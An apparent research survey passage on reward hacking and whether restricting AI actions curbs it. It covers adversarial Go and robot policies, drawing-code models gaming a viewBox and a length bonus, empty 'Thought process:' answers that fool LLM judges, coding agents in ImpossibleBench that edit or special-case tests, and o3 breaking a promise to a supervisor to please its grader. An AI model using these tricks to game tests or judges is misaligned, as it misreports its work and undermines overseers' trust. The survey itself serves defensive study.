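where v is 1 if the detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. A faulty picture with a reward of 1.5 gets 0, while one with a reward of −0.5 keeps it. Avoiding the fault earns nothing extra, so the generator can't profit merely by satisfying the detector. The table shows how often another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, preferred the trained generator's pictures to the original's. PickScore is a publicly available preference model.

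| Use of the detector | Ban and colleagues' own preference model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Bonus | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| Veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| Average of the "none" and "veto" generators | 66.0% | 62.6% |

The veto worked far better than the bonus, but by itself it did no better than using no detector. It did change what the generator was good at, with clean text accounting for 9% of the veto-trained generator's wins, compared with 3% for the generator trained without a detector. Averaging the two generators' weights gave the best results. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the preferences came from a model, so small differences mean little.

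For stroke drawings, this kind of detector could catch written words fairly easily and allow them when the prompt calls for a street sign. Meaningless marks are harder to catch because they can look like part of the drawing. Three circles near a helicopter might be wheels, and most people would probably see the two purple marks that helped Fernando and colleagues' apple score well as decoration. Someone also has to notice each exploit before a detector can be made to catch it, and new ones may keep appearing, as they did when Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly retrained their digit network.

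## Do restricted actions reduce exploitation in reinforcement learning?

In one traffic simulation, an agent with coarser control over its cars exploited a flawed reward less. This is fairly direct evidence, because the researchers changed the agent's actions but not its reward. But other agents have exploited their rewards with as few as three available actions, and programs that made only legal moves have beaten a superhuman Go program by leading it into blunders.

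### Coarser control of a car

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on flawed proxy rewards and checked how they did on the true reward. In their traffic simulator, the agent drives some of the cars and a model of human driving controls the rest. The agent normally sets each of its cars' acceleration to any value it likes. To make its control coarser, they rounded its choice a to the nearest multiple of a step size ε:

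$$\tilde a = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{a}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

With a step size of 1, a choice of 0.7 becomes 1 and a choice of 0.3 becomes 0. With a step size of 0.1, both stay as they are.

As the steps became finer, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell, so the agent was exploiting the proxy more.

It is a little odd, however, that the agent with a step size of 0.5 earned hardly any more proxy reward than the agent with a step size of 1, since it can do everything the other agent can and more. It seems to have found a different strategy that earned about the same reward but happened to be worse for traffic. Coarse control helped here with little effect on the proxy reward, which is better than in Skalse and colleagues' cleaning robot example, where the restriction also reduced the best possible outcome.

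This is one experiment with one simulator and one network size. Pan and colleagues included it as a check on their main results, which vary the network's size. They wrote the reward formula by hand, so the agent had no learned judge to exploit. Rounding gives the agent fewer options but doesn't make them more humanlike. If anything, a car that jumps between a few fixed accelerations drives less like a person, who presses the pedal smoothly.

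We also don't know which exploit the rounding prevented. The clearest one in this simulator involves cars merging onto a highway, where the proxy reward is average speed and the true reward includes average commuting time. Agents with small networks merged by slowing the other cars slightly. Agents with large networks stopped their own cars on the ramp and never merged. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down, but it left people stuck in the stopped cars. Stopping a car doesn't require fine control, so if this was also the exploit in the rounding experiment, rounding can't have made it impossible and must have made it harder to learn or less attractive.

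### Exploits with a handful of actions

The same paper has a counterexample. In a simulated epidemic, the agent chooses each day whether to raise, lower or keep the level of social restrictions, which has five stages. A government could take any of these actions, so the action set is humanlike as well as small. The true reward counts public health, the economy and political cost, but one proxy leaves out political cost.

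Agents with large networks learned to raise restrictions early, before many signs of infection were visible. This strategy kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low, so it did well on the proxy but badly on the true reward. Pan and colleagues defined the true reward to penalize strict rules that the public can see no reason for, though some people might well prefer the early restrictions. Agents with smaller networks had the same three actions and did better on the true reward.

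An agent that chooses among three actions each day can still follow 3²⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10⁹⁵, over a 200-step test run. Reducing the number of available actions therefore limits an agent much less when it acts many times.

In another test, agents played the Atari game Riverraid with 18 actions, all movements or shots. The proxy rewarded keeping a plane in the air as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of a level while the simulator kept running, which earned them a high reward for surviving without shooting. Like Nakano's painting agents, they exploited an error in their environment, but they used ordinary moves in the real game, so replaying the moves would not have exposed the problem.

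Pan and colleagues tested a total of nine flawed rewards in their simulators. For five of them, agents with more capable networks did worse on the true reward. Whether an agent exploits its reward evidently depends on how well it can search for plans and what the reward leaves out, as well as the actions it has.

### Simulated bodies that win by falling over

An agent can also exploit a learned opponent, and researchers have studied strict limits on actions in more detail in this setting. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used games between two simulated humanoid robots. They froze a player that had learned by playing against old versions of its opponent, then trained a new player, the adversary, to beat this victim. The adversary could alter what the victim observed only by moving its own body.

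In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of games. An adversarial blocker won 86%, although it trained for less than 3% as long as the runner and never stood up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the adversary's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical one. The runner then won 99% of games. Against an ordinary blocker, the same change made the runner do worse. So the adversary had been winning by influencing what the runner observed, much as a fooling image works through a classifier's input. Blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games, so odd behaviour alone was not enough.

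In a sumo game, the adversary could not use this trick of collapsing, because a player who falls loses at once. It learned to kneel in the centre of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary opponents did. The rule therefore removed one exploit but left another, which worked well against only one of the three victims. This is some evidence that excluding bad outcomes helps, but the two games also differ in their goals and victims.

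Gleave and colleagues also tried the sumo game with four-legged "ant" robots. It takes 15 numbers to describe the position of an ant's joints, compared with 24 for the humanoid, and the adversary won much less often. They think this supports the idea that an adversary does better when it controls more of what the victim observes. That agrees with the geometry of small changes to images, but a four-legged body is presumably also harder to knock over than a two-legged one, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

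Training the runner against the adversary cut that adversary's success to around 10%. But a new adversary trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the old one had, using a different method: lying on the ground and tripping the runner. This is a more ordinary way to win, so the training may have removed the runner's strangest weakness even though it didn't reduce losses to a new adversary.

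### Legal moves in Go

The robots in those games were not especially skilled, so their weaknesses might have come from poor training. Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Their adversary could only place a stone on a legal point or pass, like any other player.

Wang and colleagues' first successful adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. They then barred KataGo from passing until passing no longer affected the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

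Another adversary, trained against the restricted program, found a different weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected its mistake only one move before the capture. The new adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level. Its success did not depend on the passing rule, since it won about as often with the rule switched off.

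Removing the easy exploit made the search for another one take more computing. Finding the passing trick took about 20 days on one graphics processor, and finding the ring attack took about 2,200. Part of that difference comes from training against versions of KataGo that look further ahead, so the restriction doesn't account for all of it.

The adversary is otherwise a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. A Go expert on the research team learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's games, then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. As with Nara and Matsui's doodles, the exploit didn't depend on superhuman precision.

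KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the ring attack to its training. After this, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version, even when that version looked ahead only a little. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further, and it began to win again. *Beyond the Board* (2024), which covers later work at the research organization FAR.AI, describes a similar attack on the December 2023 version.

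In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested stronger defences. In one, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In another, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of network from KataGo's, in case the weakness came from the network's design. The table shows how often a newly trained adversary beat each program. A visit is one step of the search a program runs before each move, so more visits make the program stronger.

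| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before any defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversaries trained for different lengths of time, so the rows are not a precise ranking of the defences. But all the defended programs lost far more games than they should have to an opponent that plays badly. Most of the reliable attacks were still ring attacks, with small differences in the stones inside the ring that would hardly trouble a human player. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing. In the nine rounds of training, finding attacks took 18 times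 as much computing as defending against them.

The researchers chose Go partly because an adversary's limited set of legal moves each turn seemed to make defence easier. The results are therefore discouraging for anyone who hopes that restricting the permitted moves will be enough to prevent exploitation. A player with few choices each turn can still reach a vast number of positions, and KataGo's training had not prepared it for all of them.

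### How an opponent differs from a judge

These experiments concern opponents, and some care is needed in applying them to judges. When the victim is frozen, the game becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem for the adversary. Gleave and colleagues write the rule for what happens next as

$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$$

where s is the current situation, $a_\alpha$ is the adversary's action, and $a_\nu$ is the action that the victim takes in that situation. The victim becomes part of the adversary's environment. A frozen judge would instead be part of the reward.

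A Go adversary has no gap between its proxy reward and its true reward, because it is trained to win and does win under the rules. Its games count as exploitation only in the looser sense that it beats one network through a specific flaw and loses to people who play much worse than that network.

An opponent may also be easier to exploit than a judge. KataGo has to choose a move every turn, and a single blunder can lose the game, whereas a judge may only have to score the final result. But KataGo can look ahead before it moves, which reduced the adversary's success. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when the undefended KataGo used ten million visits per move.

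The part of KataGo most like a judge is its estimate of who is winning. The ring attack shows that legal moves can lead to positions where this estimate is confident and completely wrong. However, no one trained the adversary to raise or lower the estimate, and neither the Go studies nor the robot study compared the success of a restricted adversary with that of one that could alter the victim's observations directly. The studies show that exploits survive a strict limit on actions, but not how many exploits the limit removed.

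### Joint control with CLIP as the judge

Some agents do have a learned judge as their reward. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid to take up poses described in a sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The reward at each moment is CLIP's similarity score between the sentence and the simulator's picture of the robot. The agent controls the robot's joints directly and has no examples of human movement to learn from. If human movements correspond to pen strokes, controlling the joints this way is the closest equivalent to controlling pixels.

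It worked surprisingly well. A person watched 100 runs of each trained agent and counted a run as a success if the robot held the right pose for at least half the run.

| Pose | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Kneeling, lotus position, standing up, arms raised, splits | 100% each |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Standing on one leg | 0% |
| Arms crossed | 0% |

For each pose, Rocamonde and colleagues tested the version of the agent with the highest CLIP reward from four training runs. If meaningless contortions had scored higher than real poses, selecting by reward would have favoured them. The perfect results for five poses therefore suggest that CLIP was hard to exploit here, at least with the amount of training they used.

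I suspect that the humanoid's body did much to limit exploitation. However the joints move, the picture always shows the same humanoid from a fixed camera. If Gleave's similar robot is a guide, about 24 numbers describe the position of its joints, as many as describe Nara and Matsui's three curves. Controlling individual joints is much finer control than choosing whole human movements, but it gives far less freedom than setting every pixel.

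The failures may include a mild form of exploitation. Rocamonde and colleagues suggest that CLIP can't tell crossed arms or hands on hips from ordinary standing. If so, an agent could earn almost the full reward by just standing there. (They think that the robot's round feet may make it impossible to stand on one leg.)

The choice of judge made a very large difference. With its actions kept the same, the agent never succeeded at the kneeling task when judged by any of the three smaller CLIP models, and always succeeded with the largest. More realistic colours in the simulator raised the agent's success rate at kneeling from 36% to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%.

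A success rate of zero could mean either that the agent exploited the smaller models or that it just failed to learn from them. *VLM-RM specifying rewards with natural language*, a post about the same research, reports that early experiments with smaller models produced behaviour that looked like reward hacking, and that this went away with larger models. The researchers were somewhat surprised to see so little of it. Their paper leaves the judge's robustness to heavier optimization for future work.

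### Choosing among human movements

In *AnySkill*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave a simulated humanoid a library of movements learned from 93 recordings of human motion, including walking, dancing, kicking and greeting. A network called the low-level controller learned to reproduce these movements in a physics simulator, with each movement specified by a code of 64 numbers. A discriminator rewarded the controller for moving like the recordings.

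They then froze the controller and trained a second network, the high-level policy, for each instruction. Six times a second, this policy picks a code, and the controller turns it into joint movements. The reward for the policy is

$$r = \omega_c \cos(f_I, f_d) + \omega_s\, e^{-4\lVert z - \hat z\rVert}$$

where $f_I$ and $f_d$ are CLIP's vectors for the picture of the body and the instruction, z is the code that the policy picked, $\hat z$ is a code sampled from those of the human recordings, and the two ω values are weights. The last term gives a bonus for staying close to codes from real movements. The agent therefore has humanlike actions and a separate incentive to use them in their usual range, and we can't tell from its results which of the two matters more.

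Twenty-four people rated the agent's movements for five new instructions on a scale from 0 to 10. They gave the movements 6.16 for carrying out the instruction and 6.23 for looking natural. Two earlier systems that also use CLIP to generate human motion received 4.29 and 3.16 for carrying out the instruction, and both received less than 5 for looking natural. But those systems differ from this one in many ways besides the library.

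It is tempting to compare these results with joint control, but almost everything else differs too.

| | Rocamonde and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent controls | Joints | Codes for learned human movements |
| CLIP model | The largest of four tested | A much smaller one |
| Instructions | Eight, mostly still poses | Five that need whole-body movement |
| Measure of success | Share of runs in the right pose | Average rating from 0 to 10 |

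People thought that the agent with the movement library did fairly well with the smaller CLIP model, even though that model is smaller than two of the models with which the other agent never learned to kneel. Perhaps a library makes a weak judge more usable by excluding most of the contortions that the judge would overrate. Confirming this would require testing both kinds of control with the same judge and the same instructions.

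Cui and colleagues did not test their system without the library, but they did keep the library and change other parts of the system, which gives some idea of what the library can't do by itself.

| Version, all with the movement library | Carries out the instruction | Looks natural | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 6.16 | 6.23 | 24.18 |
| No early restarts when the score keeps falling | 5.05 | 4.88 | 21.89 |
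| Original instructions, not rewritten to be more specific | 3.06 | 4.48 | 20.76 |
| Reward from Rocamonde and colleagues | 3.15 | 4.36 | 19.46 |
| Extra reward for moving at a desired velocity | 2.73 | 4.42 | 18.39 |

The row with the reward from Rocamonde and colleagues uses their way of adjusting CLIP's score, but the agent still picks movements from the library, so the row's low ratings are not evidence against joint control.

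The naturalness ratings are the most informative, since the library should provide natural movement. They ranged from 4.36 to 6.23 even though every version used the same human movements. An agent can evidently combine humanlike movements in ways that don't look human, as Akten and Grierson's program did with pen lines.

These agents showed little sign of exploiting CLIP. The versions with higher CLIP scores generally also got higher ratings from people. The best score, 24.18, is presumably a similarity of about 0.24 multiplied by 100. That is below CLIP's usual score for a well-matched photograph and caption, and far below what Freiberger and colleagues reached by adjusting pixels. A simulated body may be unable to produce the pictures that CLIP overrates most. One result could suggest exploitation. When the instructions involved objects such as a ball, the average CLIP score was slightly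 higher, but people's ratings were lower on every measure. However, the instructions were different, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

Drawing every picture and passing it to CLIP is slow, so Cui and colleagues trained a small network to predict CLIP's image vector directly from the body's position. This made training about ten times faster but gave the agent a second learned model whose errors it could exploit.

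The closest thing to a test of the library comes from *ASE* (2022), which describes an earlier system of the same general kind. Its agents learned tasks such as moving the tip of a sword to a target, with simple hand-written rewards. Agents that learned each task from scratch often behaved unnaturally, while those that used a layer of learned movements moved naturally. The rewards measured only the task and did not penalize strange movement, so the layer supplied a naturalness that people wanted but the rewards left out. This benefit may carry over to learned judges, but the experiment had no learned judge for the agents to exploit.

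A library of humanlike actions can't make up for everything a reward leaves out. Cui and colleagues found that their agent might not finish an instruction such as "walk in a circle", because CLIP scores one picture at a time and a single picture doesn't show the path. Each step can look human and earn a good score even if the agent never completes the circle.

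## How should actions be restricted when an AI judge supplies the reward?

Chat models, models that draw by writing code, and coding agents all exploit their judges, even though they already act in units that people use. A chat model writes tokens, and so does a model that draws by writing code, whose tokens specify circles, curves and colours for a renderer to draw. A coding agent edits files and runs commands, as a programmer does.

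Making the primitive actions more humanlike therefore offers little further benefit. Developers can still limit how long a model works, how far training shifts its writing, and which files and settings it can change. The last limit matters a good deal because several known exploits interfere with the scoring without improving the work.

### Models that write drawing code

*Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* trains language models to write SVG, a text format that lists the shapes in a picture. The model picks one token at a time, so no gradient can pass from the finished picture back to the code. Instead, during training, the model writes 64 versions of each drawing when it copies a picture and 16 when it works from a caption. The training process renders and scores them all, then makes the versions that scored above their group's average more likely.

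When the model copies a picture, the reward combines a pixel comparison, a similarity score from pretrained image networks, and a bonus for compact code. If the original code has L tokens and the model's code has ℓ, the bonus is

$$R_{\text{len}} = 1 - \left(\frac{\max(0,\; \ell - L/2)}{L}\right)^2$$

A copy as long as the original earns 0.75, and a copy half as long earns the full 1. When the model works from a caption, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B judges how well the drawing fits the caption. CLIP worked poorly as a reward here. The paper attributes this to how much the drawings differ from the natural images CLIP was trained on.

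Besides writing its prompt into the picture, the model found two exploits that had little to do with its choice of shapes. One used the "viewBox", a setting in the SVG code that determines the area the renderer draws. The model learned to make this area one unit by one unit, so the renderer produced a tiny image. The program then shrank the target to the same size before comparing them, which removed most of the detail from both and resulted in a high reward. Copying a target normally leaves little to exploit, but here the model could change how its drawing was compared with the target. Rendering every drawing at the target's size fixed this.

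The other exploit came from the bonus for compact code. Any code up to half the original's length earns the full bonus, with no minimum. The model wrote shorter and shorter code until its output became unusable. One remedy was a fixed penalty for very short code, but training was more stable when the bonus began with a weight of 0.1 and grew over time.

To stop the model from writing its prompt in the image, the program strips text elements from the code before rendering. This also removes text that belongs in the drawing, such as the words on a shop sign. A model could presumably still build letters out of curves, as CLIPDraw did. The paper also adds a larger Qwen model to the reward, so its method partly repairs the judge as well as restricting the model's actions.

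Whether the drawings improved depends on which model rates them. On captions from Flickr, a large Qwen model's average rating rose from 2.74 to 3.65 out of 5 after training on such captions, and CLIP's score rose from 22.50 to 24.42. On a set of illustrations that training had not covered, the Qwen rating rose from 3.63 to 3.95, while CLIP's score barely changed, from 29.05 to 29.06. The paper attributes this to CLIP's bias towards natural images. But the Qwen rater belongs to the same model family as the judge that supplied the reward, so some of the gain in its ratings may be specific to Qwen models. A similar concern applies to the gains that *RULER* reports on its own reward.

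### Fluent answers with nothing in them

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe an exploit they noticed when a training run collapsed. The judge, a language model called Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with a reference solution and returned YES or NO. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, just openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" with no reasoning after them, and the judge kept accepting them.

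Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten empty answers, including a blank space, a colon and the word for "solution" in several languages. The table shows how often each judge accepted them on questions from many subjects.

| Judge | Accepts "Thought process:" | Average over ten empty answers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 73.0% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.0% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.7% | 9.0% |
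| Omni-Judge, trained to check answers | 54.1% | 19.6% |
| GPT-4o | 28.9% | 10.4% |
| GPT-o1 | 3.4% | 0.9% |
| Claude 4 | 0.5% | 0.7% |

Larger judges were not necessarily safer. Within the Qwen family, the 72-billion-parameter model accepted empty answers far more often than the 7-billion-parameter model. The two best commercial judges did well here, although o1 accepted "Thought process:" as an answer to 10.8% of questions in a harder collection. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, but the small answer-checking model that Lyu and colleagues tested in 2026 had the same weakness.

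A judge that a policy fools only 1% of the time may still be unsafe to train against. During training, the policy tries many answers and repeats those that earn reward, so whether any one phrase reliably fools the judge matters more than the average over ten phrases.

No choice of primitive would have helped, because a student may well begin an honest answer with "Solution". A developer could filter out answers without a final result before they reach the judge. That would remove these strings, but the policy might then learn to add an arbitrary number.

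In the most extreme case, the policy is its own judge. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a small project, which Zhong calls mostly a toy, in which a model with 2 billion parameters answered questions, mainly about itself, and then rated its own answers from 0 to 9. Training raised the probability of the answers the model rated highly. The 60 runs produced very different models, including one that simply announced a complete draft worth "a full Band 10/10".

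### A penalty for drifting

Developers who can't say in advance which strings to forbid often penalize unusual ones. The usual training objective for a policy π, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write it, is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[U(\pi)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

where U is the judge's reward, $\pi_0$ is the model before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is a soft restriction on actions, since every string stays available at a price.

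Kwa and colleagues split the reward into true quality and an error, and prove that the penalty can fail completely if the error is heavy-tailed. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Enormous errors are then rare, but can still be common enough to make the penalty fail.

A policy can earn a huge average reward while staying almost identical to the earlier model, with nearly all its answers no better than before. If the policy gives some class of answers a fraction α of the time, and the earlier model gave them with a much smaller probability q, the divergence is roughly α log(α/q). Suppose the earlier model earns a reward above x with probability 1/x², so it earns more than 1,000 once in a million answers. A policy that does so 1% of the time gains about 10 or more in average reward, with a divergence of 0.09.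 One that earns more than a million once in 100,000 answers gains at least as much, with a divergence of 0.00016.

If the probability of a reward above x were $e^{-x}$ instead, the same gain would require a divergence of about 10, no matter how large x was. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed like this and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets the true quality of the best policy rise without bound.

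They tested two reward models on tens of thousands of sampled texts and found mostly light tails, with one ambiguous case. They also searched one of the models for strings that it overrated. A policy that used the best such string 1% of the time would have raised its average reward by less than 0.03, with a divergence of more than 13, so the penalty works very well against this kind of gibberish.

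The penalty should work much less well against "Solution", because it depends on how improbable an answer was under the earlier model, and an empty phrase in plain English may not have been very improbable. Suppose the earlier model would have stopped after that word once in a million answers. A policy that always does so has a divergence of about 14. With β at 0.01, the penalty is 0.14, while a judge that accepts every empty answer gives a reward of 1. If honest work scores 0.5 on average, the exploit still scores much higher, at 0.86. Raising β to 0.1 would make the exploit score lower than honest work, but would also hold back any honest improvement that needs new ways of writing.

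A judge that answers only YES or NO can't give a huge reward, so the heavy-tailed failure can't occur. But the independence condition clearly fails, because the judge's error is largest for answers with no content. In Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run, the divergence surged as the answers shrank, so it is worth monitoring as a warning sign even where the penalty doesn't prevent an exploit.

The drawing-code paper switches the penalty off, which in its copying experiments raised rewards further and reduced the computing needed for training. The paper argues that SVG's strict syntax and strong rewards already keep the model within a narrow range. The syntax thus acts as a hard limit in place of the penalty's soft one. The exploits the paper reports suggest that this limit was looser than it seemed, because a one-unit viewBox is valid SVG.

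### What a coding agent can reach

Coding agents let researchers separate how an agent works from what it can access. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests for programming tasks so that they contradict the written specification. For example, a test might require 3 from a function that should return 2. The agent is instructed to follow the specification, so if it passes every test, it must have cheated. The collection includes 349 tasks from real software projects and 103 shorter problems, each in two versions.

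GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the project tasks when one expected value in the tests was wrong, and on 54% when the tests contradicted each other. A programmer could carry out any of the steps the agents used to cheat. Some agents edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that recognized a test and returned the expected value, or that counted its calls and returned a different answer on the second. GPT-5 once created an object that evaluated as equal to any string, so two tests that required different values both passed.

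Zhong and colleagues then changed only the agent's access to the tests. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks and prevented agents from cheating by editing the tests. This helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing. It helped less with GPT-5 and o3, which had cheated in several ways, most of which need only read access.

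Giving agents more tools can increase cheating even when the tools don't give them access to anything new. In the simpler setup for project tasks, an agent could only issue commands to the computer, which was already enough to change any file. The richer setup added a text editor and other tools that made the work easier, and both honest performance and cheating rose. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the models had mostly trained with such tools and were more inclined to cheat in a familiar setting.

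Other changes left the agent's access alone.

| Change | Tasks | Effect on cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Short problems | GPT-5 from 92% to 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Software projects | GPT-5 from 66% to 54% |
| Option to stop and call for a person | Software projects | GPT-5 from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12% |
| No repeated submissions | Software projects | Average over all models from 38% to 33% |

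The option to stop is surprising because it adds an action. Without it, an agent could only keep submitting and had no honest way to finish an impossible task. When the models could report the fault in the tests, two of them usually did. The option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less, and it slightly reduced performance on the solvable tasks.

These figures describe models that had finished training, and the tests are fixed programs, not learned judges. A model trained for a long time against locked tests might use the remaining methods more often, much as new adversaries found other ways to beat KataGo after each repair.

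### Training that strengthens grader-pleasing

A model may exploit a judge by habit or because it works out what the judge rewards. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking, which is about what a model does, from reward-seeking, which is about why. Meinke gives an example of reward-seeking without reward hacking, in which a model considers writing code that merely recognizes the tests, but solves the problem properly only because it reasons that a grader would probably catch the shortcut.

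*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to test whether a model seeks reward. Two copies of the model are each trained on a different set of invented documents. One set says that the grader rewards finishing the task and the company's leadership values honesty. The other says that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership values finishing the task. If each copy then does what its documents say the grader rewards, the model is seeking reward. Stating what the grader rewards in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model might disbelieve it or recognize a test.

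They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 taken from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model has promised a supervisor that it will be honest and can finish its task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Breaks promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
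| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Later versions also sided with the grader more on average in 14 coding tests with neutral choices, such as which quotation marks to use. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties, such as users and developers, against each other, so the model had not just become more impressionable.

Hiding or locking the judge doesn't remove this tendency. One version of o3 found a grading file in its workspace and added an unrelated piece of code because the file checked for it. Better file permissions would have stopped that. But in the promise test, the model had no grading file to find. It acted on beliefs it had acquired in training, which restricting its tools can't change. Such a model will probably look for exploits that the restriction still allows.

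More training against bad behaviour may not remove the tendency either. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward earns the same reward as one that aims to do the task well, so training has nothing to penalize. Correcting the model in one setting may only teach it what graders reward in that setting.

It is unclear how general the effect is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. The variety of the training may matter. *Physics of RL* presents a toy mathematical model in which more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even if it was very improbable at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers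 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a formal account of which training pressures make a trait more common. Højmark and colleagues expect further training to strengthen reward-seeking, because following the grader's preferences scores well in many environments. A habit of editing test files, by contrast, helps only where there are test files.

Closing exploits one at a time may not be enough. Each fix makes one trick less useful, but a model that reasons about its grader loses little from it.

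### Choosing what to restrict

Restricting actions is most attractive when an exploit needs an action that honest work doesn't. A programmer can usually fix a bug without editing the tests, and a model can draw without controlling the size of the judge's copy of the target, so removing these actions barely limits honest work. Restrictions also work when the developer can't retrain the judge, and if properly enforced, they don't weaken as the model improves. But it is hard to find all these actions beforehand, since the viewBox looks like an ordinary part of a drawing until a model uses it to erase the target. Hiding the judge entirely is safer, but it also hides the tests that help agents learn what the code should do. A developer could show the agent some of the tests and score it on others, although ImpossibleBench didn't try this.

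Any such restriction should include an honest way to stop. If every permitted action leads to a failed test, training will favour whichever dishonest route is left. However, a model may learn to use this option to give up on hard tasks, so the reward for stopping must depend on whether the task really was faulty.

For a coding agent, the closest equivalent to a humanlike primitive is a step that people can check. Zhong and colleagues asked two Claude models to look for cheating in records of coding agents' work. The models caught 86 to 89% of cases in short problems but only 42 to 65% in software projects. These are different kinds of task, so we can't attribute the whole difference to size. In one case the models missed, an agent had preferred an outdated setting because the test required it, and defended this as "backward compatibility". Smaller, self-contained changes would probably be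 easier to check, but many real tasks require changes across several files, and splitting them up takes time. The people or models that check the steps also become part of the judge, and an agent can exploit them with a convincing excuse.

The evidence for limiting precision and length is mixed. Coarser control reduced exploitation in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulator. Forbidding repeated submissions lowered cheating by five points on average, but it also lowered the pass rate on solvable projects from 83% to 80%. For text, a maximum length would not have prevented "Solution", which is shorter than almost any honest answer, and rewarding brevity ruined the drawing code. A maximum length seems useful mainly where exploits accumulate over many steps or shapes. Someone should also check that the shortest permitted output can't earn a high reward.

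Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Zhao and colleagues found that majority voting and asking the judge to reason step by step were not reliable defences and could make matters worse. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, compares several estimates of the reward an action will lead to, along with the ratings of simulated annotators, and gives less weight to actions on which they differ. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in simple grid worlds. The method assumes that rewards are wrong mainly where estimates disagree. If all the judges accepted "Thought process:", they would agree, so the method would not discount the reward. It may also discourage good but unusual answers.

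A held-out judge takes less compute than a panel because it only has to score occasional samples. The disagreement between CLIP and Qwen on the drawings suggests that it should come from a different model family than the training judge. It stops being held out once developers use it to choose which version of a model to keep, since they will then tend to keep versions that it happens to overrate.

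The case for improving the judge is strongest when an exploit uses the same actions as honest work. For example, no restriction on writing can block the single word "Solution" as a complete answer and still allow every honest answer that starts with it, unless some check reads what follows, and that check is itself a small judge. Singha makes the related point that an agent can obey every safety limit and still exploit a reward that measures the wrong thing. Improving the judge also doesn't remove outputs that users may want.

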